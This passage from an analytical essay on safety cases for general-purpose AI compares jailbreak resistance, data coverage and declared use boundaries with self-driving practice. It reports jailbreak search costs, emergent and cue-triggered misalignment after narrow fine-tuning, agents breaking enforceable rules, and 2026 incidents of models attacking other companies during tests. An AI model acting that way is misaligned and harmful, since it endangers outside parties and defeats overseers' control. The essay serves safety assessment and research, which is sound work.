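| Cheap first check, stronger second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version, first check on the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The system refused one request in 2,000 during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says it adds roughly 1 percent to computation. The drop in refusals and added computation is well established. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last row rests on a single vulnerability. If the production version were no more robust than the first system, we would expect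 198,000 attempts to produce 3.7 vulnerabilities, but there would still be one or none about 12 percent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the protected model, the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-check system in the third row, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the report, the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system and more than seven hours in another released six months later, about 40 times the effort. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. One would expect this if each system had so many weaknesses that fixing the known ones left others in place, much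 as in Koopman's world with 100,000 kinds of surprise. The rising effort suggests that the remaining weaknesses are at least harder to find.

Progress has also been uneven. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time a rough metric, and these times reflect the skill of one expert team, so a novice would presumably need much longer. He attributes the gains mainly to targeted investment. In a public competition the institute ran with a security company, a model's general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its robustness, so developers cannot count on more capable models being harder to jailbreak.

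In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of making four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That cost would deter a curious teenager but not a well-funded group. Safeguards have therefore reduced the risk by making the search much more expensive for some models and topics, but a safety case cannot treat a failure as out of reach merely because it is rare.

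### Interference with cars

People also interfere with cars deliberately, for example by covering a stop sign or stepping in front of a robotaxi knowing it will brake. Sinha and colleagues describe similar threats to general-purpose robots, including attackers who edit warning signs out of the camera images and users who probe for commands that get past the safety checks. F(n) applies to these attackers too, so cars and robots differ from language models only in degree.

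The difference in degree is large, mainly because trying to trick a car takes more time and carries more risk. If it takes ten minutes to stage one trick at an intersection, 10,000 attempts take almost 70 days without a break. The participants in Anthropic's public test averaged nearly 900 chats each in a week, and they could take part from home. A person in the road also risks injury or arrest, and the car's cameras may record them. A covered sign affects only the cars that pass it, whereas a jailbreak can work for anyone with access to the same model until the developer blocks it.

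This advantage depends on attackers having to search for failures on the road. If they obtained a copy of a car's perception software, they could search on their own computers and go to the road only once, to use a trick that might work on every car running that software. Sinha and colleagues add that many robot models are too large to run on board and rely on remote servers, which gives attackers another way in. They also point out that a robot's ability to follow free-form instructions creates more opportunities for abuse. If a car took such instructions from its passengers, they could search for failures much as chatbot users do, and finding one could cause a crash.

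## Whether coverage in the data makes behavior reliable

Coverage is the only one of the open-world argument's four premises that concerns the model, since the others concern the world and the dataset. It holds that a learned system behaves reliably only in conditions its data represent, which makes coverage necessary for reliable behavior. Driving engineers usually also assume that coverage is sufficient. Koopman comes close to stating this when he writes of the presumption that any new point inside a cluster of training data "will be handled properly".

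The open-world argument requires only that coverage be necessary for reliable behavior. A developer who bases a safety case on complete data also needs coverage to be sufficient, because complete data would not support the case if the model could still misbehave under the conditions they cover.

### Accuracy on common and rare text

To decode a shift cipher, one moves every letter back by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, whatever the message. Yet McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. They had predicted this because a system that learns by predicting the next word should do better when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant.

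Models newer than GPT-4 reason at length before they answer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model of this kind. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. On rare tasks, though, its accuracy dropped much less than earlier models' accuracy did. For example, it sorted lists into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into the usual order, with a clear gap only when every word began with the same letter.

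*ShadowBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested whether models can retrieve an entity whose name the prompt withholds. The frontier models did better on well-known entities than on obscure ones in every category.

The largest gap comes from programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 short problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript. The models then had to solve the same problems in five languages that hardly anyone uses. One of these, Brainfuck, has eight commands that work on a tape of memory cells. GitHub lists about 2,000 repositories tagged with it, against roughly 685,000 for Python. Even with the documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11.2 percent of the problems in any of these languages, and three worked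 examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. The comparison mixes rarity with difficulty, because the designers made these languages awkward on purpose, but it looks like strong support for the premise.

### What happens when the model has tools

The picture changed within months. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, set the same problems to agents that could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit each solution up to three times. The results for GPT-5.4 on Brainfuck, at the same reasoning setting in both studies, show how much the conditions matter:

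| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Answer once, with documentation | 2 |
| Revise up to five times after seeing the program's output | 5 |
| Work as an agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Work as an agent, by any method | 79 |

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck code, rather than writing the Brainfuck themselves, and tested the code before submitting it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-byte output passed.

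A defender of the coverage premise could reply that the training data covered the condition indirectly, because they contain plenty of Python. This reply has some support, since GPT-5.4 solved far fewer problems when Sharma and colleagues prohibited generators. But it doesn't help a safety case. An auditor who looked up Brainfuck in a table of covered conditions would have predicted failure, and could not have told from the table which models would find a way around the gap. Kimi K2.5 had the same tools and solved 5 percent of the Brainfuck problems.

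ARC-AGI-3 provides another test, in which an agent has to explore unfamiliar games and work out their rules and goals without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9 percent with an older model's 7.8 percent on the standard harness, even though the setups differed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect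 of such settings.

The 62.7 percent figure is fairer, and it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only handle what their data contain. Astra may have practiced on similar games, which would make the format familiar, but it would still have had to discover each new game's rules.

Mathematics should be an even cleaner test, because a solution to an open problem cannot be in the training data. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. But a problem listed as open may already have been solved. Sharma and Chopra cite a study in which Google's Gemini worked through 700 conjectures from a database of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It addressed 13 of them, eight by finding an existing solution in the literature and five with solutions that seemed to be new.

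This evidence counts against the claim that reliable behavior strictly requires coverage in the data. Models sometimes succeed far outside anything their data visibly represent, though they still tend to do worse on rare material. The evidence is consistent with a weaker premise, that reliability falls as the data get thinner.

### Ability in new situations and safe conduct

These tests all measure ability, and ability in a new situation is only weak evidence of safe conduct there. In a game or a programming task, the environment reveals mistakes. An agent whose program crashes can read the error and try again, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved even if two earlier submissions failed. A chat model that tells someone how to make a poisonous gas gets no error message and cannot withdraw the answer. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file might notice its mistake only after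 the file is gone.

A benchmark score also measures how often a system succeeds, while a safety case mostly concerns its worst failures. An agent that completes 99 percent of its tasks may be unacceptable if the remaining 1 percent includes emptying a customer's database.

Ability can even make the problem worse. The coding agents wrote generators without being told to, which was clever and allowed. But an agent that finds a method nobody suggested may also find one that its developer would have prohibited, had the developer thought of it. A car may crash because it doesn't understand a situation, whereas a capable agent can do harm in an unfamiliar setting while doing everything else there correctly.

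### Errors on conditions the data cover

The driving literature gives reasons to doubt that coverage is enough. Hodge and colleagues identify regions of error within the part of the world that the model represents. These errors come from the model's structure or training, and more data would not necessarily remove them. In their example, developers choose the training settings with the best overall score, and the resulting model fails to learn one traffic sign.

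School buses in Austin, Texas, may be a real case. The local school district documented 23 incidents in which Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passed its buses, according to Education Week (2026). The violations continued after a voluntary recall in December 2025, in which Waymo updated the software of 3,000 vehicles. Electrek's *Waymo founder trashes Tesla safety as Waymos illegally pass school buses* reports the district's claim that one violation came two days after the latest software recall. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a statement in which Waymo said it was working with the district to collect data on different light patterns. In March 2026, Wired reported that the district's attempt to help train the cars had not worked.

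If Waymo added the right examples and its cars still passed the buses, coverage was not enough to make them reliable. But outsiders don't know which data went into each version of the software, or whether the examples included the situations in which the cars failed. Koopman suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions, because it may make an error hard to remove by adding data. He calls this speculation. Waymo says its vehicles have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do.

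Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment on language models in *The Riddle Riddle*. They changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles so that the trick disappeared. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered 84.9 percent of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5 percent correctly compared with 50.5 percent of the originals.

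Fascendini and colleagues also checked which riddles the models had memorized by giving them the first 40 percent of the text and asking them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. In the terms used earlier for completeness, the two texts are very close together, yet the example of one made the response to the other worse. A table of covered conditions would count the altered riddle as covered unless the table's tolerance was fine enough to separate texts that differ by one word.

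The models in this experiment answered without extended reasoning, which probably made the effect larger. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and found that prompting models to think step by step helped reliably but did not close the gap. Some models also avoid defaulting to the familiar answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized most of the altered riddles as altered. The same mistake could be dangerous on a medical question that closely resembles a common one but differs in a detail that makes the usual answer unsafe.

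### When narrow training changes conduct everywhere

The riddles show an example affecting its close neighbors. Emergent misalignment is a much wider effect, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. Its 6,000 examples showed an assistant writing insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

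Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 preregistered questions. Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user requests the same vulnerable code for a security course. Training on that version mostly did not produce the effect, so the code alone could not explain it.

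Newer models vary enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to produce the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, on questions outside the subject of the training data. Their score is the share of the remaining room for worsening that fine-tuning used up:

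Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad behavior before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. If 20 percent of answers were bad before and 60 percent after, Δ is 0.5. Average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same prompts with good answers, Δ stayed near zero, so the content of the answers caused the increase, not fine-tuning itself.

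Ministral, at one extreme, also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect confusion. At the other extreme, the fine-tuning method could reach only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, which may explain why almost nothing changed. It is too early to conclude that newer models are immune. The original dataset, insecure code, also has a much weaker effect on these open models than on GPT-4o. Averaged over all eight models, it produced practically no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, although discrimination rose by 0.18 on the broader test.

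Nadaf describes two families of explanation for why training on insecure code would change a model's answers about money. On the inference account, the examples are evidence about the kind of author who would write them. The model already represents such characters, and training moves it toward a malicious or reckless one, so it answers every question as that character would. On the accumulation account, training adjusts the model in whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behavior.

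Nadaf tested this on a model with 14 billion parameters. He had it read identical answers twice, with the speaker described once as dangerously reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the directions in which its internal activity differed. These directions were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code, before any harmful training. When he blocked them during fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

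This favors the view that the model uses a character it already had. It also fits a finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) that a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so it may have prevented learning more generally. All the measurements come from one model, whose judged answers did not show the contrast with the security-course version. Domingues and colleagues consider the explanation unsettled because researchers have tested each theory on different models and data.

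The coverage premise is that a training example teaches the model only about the condition it shows and similar ones. If the inference account is even partly right, an example also shifts the model's general character, which affects its behavior in conditions that other examples already covered well.

Requiring a dataset to be accurate as well as complete would catch the 6,000 examples of insecure code, but not all data that causes emergent misalignment. Researchers have also produced it from examples that an auditor checking each one separately would approve, such as facts that together identify a particular person or statements of aesthetic taste.

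### Ability that reaches further than safety training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called a related problem mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, so a model's abilities extend to many languages, formats and styles. Safety training uses far fewer examples and covers a smaller range. The model therefore understands some inputs well enough to act on them but does not apply its safety training to them.

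The risky inputs are those a model can handle competently but on which safety training doesn't shape its behavior. For example, a model might be fluent in Welsh because its pretraining corpus contained Welsh books and websites, although nearly all the examples of refusing dangerous requests were in English. Whether it also refuses in Welsh depends on how far its refusal training generalizes. Better pretraining expands the range of inputs the model can handle, so the set of risky inputs grows unless the influence of safety training expands too.

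A self-driving car tends to lose competence outside its training data, whereas a language model in its weak region stays competent and may lose only its restraint.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) illustrate how training can correct conduct in one setting and leave it unchanged in another. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the mixture. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But with instructions to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent, and it was still 22.3 percent when only a fifth of the data was insecure code.

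The cue that triggers misaligned answers doesn't have to look technical. After training on recipes, 20 percent of them for poisoned fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training the model on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations also failed to remove cue-triggered misalignment.

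Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the security-course control. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data had seemed well behaved, but they misbehaved when a question included cues from the training prompts. The experiments are small and artificial, and the researchers planted the bad examples on purpose. But developers also dilute bad examples with a lot of good data in real training, and they could mistake the same apparent good behavior for success. How far tests can detect this is a question for behavioral assurance.

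In the Python result, the mixture contained no harmless answers in code format, and adding some might well have helped. That could be read as a point in favor of coverage, but the developer would have had to know which combination to add, and there are as many candidates as there are features of a prompt.

### A complete dataset and an unsafe model

Even if a developer could prove that a language model's training data was complete for some domain, they would still have most of the safety case to write. Adding examples to a complete dataset cannot make it incomplete, because every condition that had a close example still has one. So if completeness guaranteed safety, adding examples could never make the model unsafe. Yet a few thousand examples of insecure code changed how GPT-4o answered ordinary questions, which its earlier training had presumably covered thoroughly.

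Coverage is not necessary for reliable behavior, so a gap in the data does not imply that the model will fail there. This helps developers by weakening the strongest form of the open-world argument, that no feasible amount of data could be enough. It does little for a particular safety case, because the developer still has to show where the model generalizes safely and cannot do that by listing what the data contains.

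In driving, a proof that the training data is complete would be valuable if anyone could produce one, because adding data usually improves performance in the conditions it depicts, though school buses may be an exception. For a general-purpose language model, even a proof of completeness for a declared domain would not establish that the model behaves safely, so the case for dropping the completeness claim is stronger than in driving. Developers still have good reasons to inspect their data, such as removing poisoned examples or finding languages in which the model has seen no refusals, but these checks support a safety case only alongside evidence about the trained model.

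## Setting a boundary on what a general-purpose model is used for

General-purpose models have no defined domain of use, and the obvious reply from safety engineers is to define one. The developer, or a company that builds a product on the model, would declare what the model is for and assess it only for that use, as car manufacturers do with an operational design domain (ODD).

### One assessment for each use

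Khlaaf (2023) makes the most detailed proposal in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits and posted as a preprint in 2026. Khlaaf argues that nobody can evaluate the risk of general models without an operating envelope, because the models have too many applications and each brings its own risks. A buyer also can't learn from an audit of a model's general properties under what conditions the model stops working as intended.

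Aviation regulators do not face this problem, because they approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. There is no standard way to certify a "generic" vehicle, and Khlaaf sees no reason to assume that evaluators must first work out how to test a general model on every conceivable task. A company that wants to use one model in ten applications should instead do ten assessments, because the same hazard may have different causes and consequences in each application. For example, an invented date in a press release is embarrassing, while one in a medication record can injure someone.

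Khlaaf also argues that a system can do exactly what its makers intend and still cause harm. If a hospital wants shorter letters and gets them, a patient may still suffer because a letter left out a detail the family doctor needed. The declared use is therefore only a starting point for assessors looking for hazards.

### A hospital discharge-summary assistant

Roads and weather are of little use for describing a text system, so Khlaaf replaces them with five categories. The table applies these categories to an invented assistant that drafts discharge summaries, the letters in which a hospital tells a patient's family doctor what happened during the stay and what should happen next.

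| Category | What it covers | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and the task | Health care; drafting a letter from one patient's record, with no diagnosis and no advice to patients |
| Users | People who operate, correct or supply data to the system, and people it describes | The hospital doctor who checks and signs, the family doctor who reads the letter, the patient |
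| Vector | The parts and interfaces through which a hazard can arise | Typed notes, scanned letters, laboratory results, the model, the editing screen |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, race, disability or language | Older patients with long medication lists; patients who spoke through an interpreter |
| Assets | What the organization has to protect | Confidential records, staff time |

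Assessors then look for hazards that could arise when the categories combine. For each hazard, they record a source, a trigger and the possible effects. They rate its severity from 1 (catastrophic, including death) to 4, and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable).

For example, a consultant stops a patient's blood thinner on the last day and records the change only in a scanned letter. The assistant misses the scan and lists the drug as current, so the family doctor keeps prescribing it and the patient bleeds. The severity is 1, and an error that occurs in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 cases is "occasional" (C) in Khlaaf's scheme, so the hazard would score 1C. The hospital might respond with a rule that compares the draft with the pharmacy's record and holds the letter until a doctor resolves any difference. If the error then became "remote", the score would be 1D, and the assessors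 would repeat the exercise until the remaining risk was acceptable.

A general test of the model would probably miss this hazard, because it depends on the hospital's scanner and on where its consultants write things down. To do the analysis, the hospital must also decide what the signing doctor is supposed to do. Khlaaf warns that just mentioning a "human in the loop" obscures the risk, and borrows a list of possible roles that range from correcting errors to being a "warm body". A doctor who signs forty drafts at the end of a shift may be closer to a warm body.

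The frequency rating is the weak part. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood out of scope and calls it an open problem, since a model's designers decide how it learns but not what it learns. Without a reliable frequency, the hospital knows the hazard exists and how bad it could be, but it has to guess the C in 1C.

### Upstream and downstream assessment

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this kind of work downstream assessment because it examines a system in its context of use. Upstream assessment examines the model itself, including what it could help somebody do, before anyone has settled on an application. They cite a Chinese governance framework that similarly distinguishes risks inherent in a model from risks in its applications.

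They use an electric motor to explain why a component is hard to assess out of context. Suppose a motor sometimes stops without warning. In a desk fan this is a nuisance, but in a hoist lifting a patient out of bed it could be fatal. The manufacturer can measure how often the motor stops, but cannot tell how dangerous that is without knowing what the motor drives. A language model is harder to assess because its developer cannot even publish a failure rate that would hold for every buyer. How often the model leaves something out of a summary, for example, depends on the documents it summarizes.

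McDermid, Jia and Habli put the claim that data is complete in the argument for a specific purpose, which seems the right place for it. Their argument for the general-purpose model relies instead on capability tests, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and guardrails (checks that developers put around a model). They also want developers to tell downstream engineers how a model can deviate from what its users intend, and why. If a developer reported that its model tends to overlook the word "not" in long documents, for example, the hospital's assessors could add that to their list of triggers.

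This kind of communication matters most when the model is closed, meaning the developer sells access but keeps the model and its training data private. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) report that general-purpose systems are already entering safety-critical products, from clinical assistants to software that explains an automated car's decisions in real time. Established assurance methods assume a specific context, and the way these models are developed can be too complex for those methods. The paper builds on *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), a general framework for safety arguments, and sets out what companies that integrate closed models should consider at both levels.

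*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by the same three researchers, explains why a missing development history is a problem. In older safety industries, evidence for a safety case accumulates from the start of development until the system is retired. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and tests are only one part of the evidence. The paper criticizes safety cases for frontier models that rely mainly on tests at release. A hospital supplier that buys access to a closed model has little choice but to rely on such tests, since it took no part in the model's development. It can offer evidence from the whole development process only for the software it builds around the model.

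Building that software may be most of the work. In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, Alexander (2026), a safety researcher at the University of York, includes summarizing the results of medical investigations among the uses that need a wider system around the model to prevent, catch and monitor errors. Creating that system may be closer to building custom software than to using a purchased program, and a use that worked in a prototype may turn out not to be viable. If the British medicines regulator (MHRA) classes the assistant as a medical device, the manufacturer must also manage its risks throughout the product's life. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report* interprets the existing rules as requiring evidence of consistent behavior across varied clinical scenarios, but acknowledges that their drafters did not have generative AI in mind.

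*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers, integrators and others in the chain each take on the tasks for which they have substantially better information or ability than the rest. Model developers should identify the uses, misuses and abuses they can reasonably foresee, and industry-specific applications may need further guidance. This rule is sensible, but some hazards require knowledge from both the developer and the integrator. For example, if the developer replaces the model with a new version that reads abbreviations differently, it doesn't know which abbreviations the hospital uses, and the supplier may not know that anything has changed.

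### Two standards in EU law

The EU's AI Act has a similar division. Article 10 requires data to be complete in view of the intended purpose, but only for high-risk systems and only "to the best extent possible". A provider can therefore meet this standard without proving that no gap remains.

Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act set out the duties for general-purpose models, and neither requires complete data. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every provider must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause harm on a wide scale, the provider must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents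 and protect the model against cyberattacks. Releasing a model under an open license does not exempt its developer from these extra duties.

This is a sensible way to allocate duties, but it leaves a gap when a system stays general and its users choose the task in their prompts. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains that the Act imposes strong safety engineering requirements on model providers only if the model has systemic risk, and on system providers only if the system is high-risk. Suppose a doctor pastes a patient's notes into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a discharge letter. The use is the same as with the hospital's assistant, but Article 10 may not apply to the chatbot's provider, who never declared a medical purpose.

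The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Of the two sets, the EU can currently enforce only the general-purpose duties, which do not mention completeness.

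The European Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for inadequate safety measures is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such a request does not establish a violation.

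Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One concerned model security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Those summaries should help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, but a safety reviewer would learn little from them about whether the data covers the situations in which a model could do harm.

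### Declaring a boundary and enforcing it

An automated car can compare its position with a map and turn off self-driving outside the declared area. A general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent map, and terms of use that exclude medical advice do not stop people from asking for it. To enforce a boundary, a company has to build it into the product, mainly by limiting which tools the model can use and checking each action against fixed rules.

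Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied when such a boundary can be set. They distinguish domain-specific agents, such as an airline's booking assistant that can only look up, change and refund tickets, from general-purpose agents with broad tools such as a command line and internet access. They reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, looking for rules that someone could check against the agent's actions. Only five benchmarks, all for domain-specific agents, had such rules for the agent as a whole. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents did.

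Most benchmarks instead require the agent to use common sense. One tests whether an agent refuses to forge a passport, although it hasn't been told that safety takes priority over the user's request. Others include an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word. One privacy benchmark requires the agent to ask permission every time it shares personal information, while another requires it to judge whether the social setting makes sharing acceptable.

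Benchmarks include only the rules researchers chose to write down, so the missing rules don't prove that nobody could write them for a general-purpose agent. But writing them would be hard. "Never cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken" is a clear rule for an assistant with an airline's tools, and a general agent would need thousands like it for tasks its developer has not thought of. 20 of the 25 domain-specific benchmarks also lacked such rules, so a narrow purpose doesn't guarantee them.

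Hong and colleagues then examined three sets of rules, for an airline assistant, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 74 percent of the rules, nearly always with simple checks, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. They ran agents with the rules only in their instructions, then again with code that blocked forbidden actions.

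| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without blocking | Tasks completed, without and with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36%, 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68%, 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59%, 67% |
| Medical records, user trying to cause a violation | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured |

With blocking, the share of runs that broke a rule fell to zero, which was certain in advance because the same code defined violations and blocked them. Blocking did not make the agents less useful. They completed significantly more tasks in the in-car and medical tests, perhaps because an agent that receives an error message can try another way. The airline gains were too small to rule out chance. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are no longer the newest models, and the stronger of the two broke far fewer rules, so current models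 may break fewer rules even without blocking. That would only lower the rate of violations, whereas the code rules out particular actions.

Code is much less help in controlling what a model writes. Hong and colleagues could not use code to enforce rules against invented information, rules about tone, or rules that call for common sense, such as judging whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation. In the medical set, code could enforce only 34 of 57 rules. A language model wrote that set, so a hospital's own rules might differ. For the discharge assistant, code can ensure that the model opens only one patient's record and that no letter leaves without a signature, and it can catch some errors by comparing medication lists. But it cannot check whether a paragraph about the patient's stay is accurate, and such paragraphs make up most of what the assistant produces.

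### Harms that a declared use does not rule out

A model that could help somebody make a weapon keeps that ability when a hospital uses it to write letters. A doctor would find it hard to get anything but letters from a product with a single "Draft" button and no box for free text. But the same model may also be available through other products, and a thief who copied it could ignore every declared use. McDermid, Jia and Habli discuss harms that come from capability as "particular risks".

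A separate assessment for each use can miss these risks. The hospital, the airline and the car company might each correctly conclude that their own product gives nobody meaningful help with a weapon, while no one assesses the underlying model. Khlaaf's approach therefore also needs an assessment of that model. Several developers already do this using capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

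Legislators can also set a boundary by prohibiting particular uses. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading through their services. A ban like this can reduce a specific harm, but it leaves every other use open, so it does not define the domain that a completeness claim needs.

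Events in 2026 showed how far a declared boundary can differ from a real one. According to cash.ch, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to acknowledge that their models had attacked other companies during test runs, which nobody had planned. A test environment should be one of the easiest boundaries to keep, since the evaluators choose the tasks, tools and network connections, and no customer is involved. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also cited incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organizations. The targets included companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

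These incidents involved agents that could act on computer networks, so they are weaker evidence about an assistant that can only read one record and write a draft. But the two might run on the same model and differ only in the software around it. A safety case that relies on a boundary therefore needs evidence that this software works, including when a capable model takes actions that its developers did not expect.

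The incidents also raised the question of when the AI Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The AI Office has asked both companies for information about the incidents. If the companies contest the Commission's reading, a court may have to decide whether a model's escape from a test counts as a release by its developer.

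### The driving argument inside a bounded use

If the hospital's boundary holds, the hospital can state what its data must cover to be complete. It also has other advantages that a chatbot's developer lacks. It knows roughly what mix of cases to expect from last year's records. Only staff can log in, so far fewer people can search for inputs that make the system fail, although someone could still plant instructions in a referral letter from outside.

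The hospital can also check its data against a list of combinations, as Hawkins did for stop signs. With 20 departments, four ranges for length of stay, four for number of medicines, five age bands and three destinations (home, a care home, another hospital), there are 4,800 combinations. A hospital that discharges 50,000 patients a year would have about ten cases for each on average, though some combinations would have hundreds and others none.

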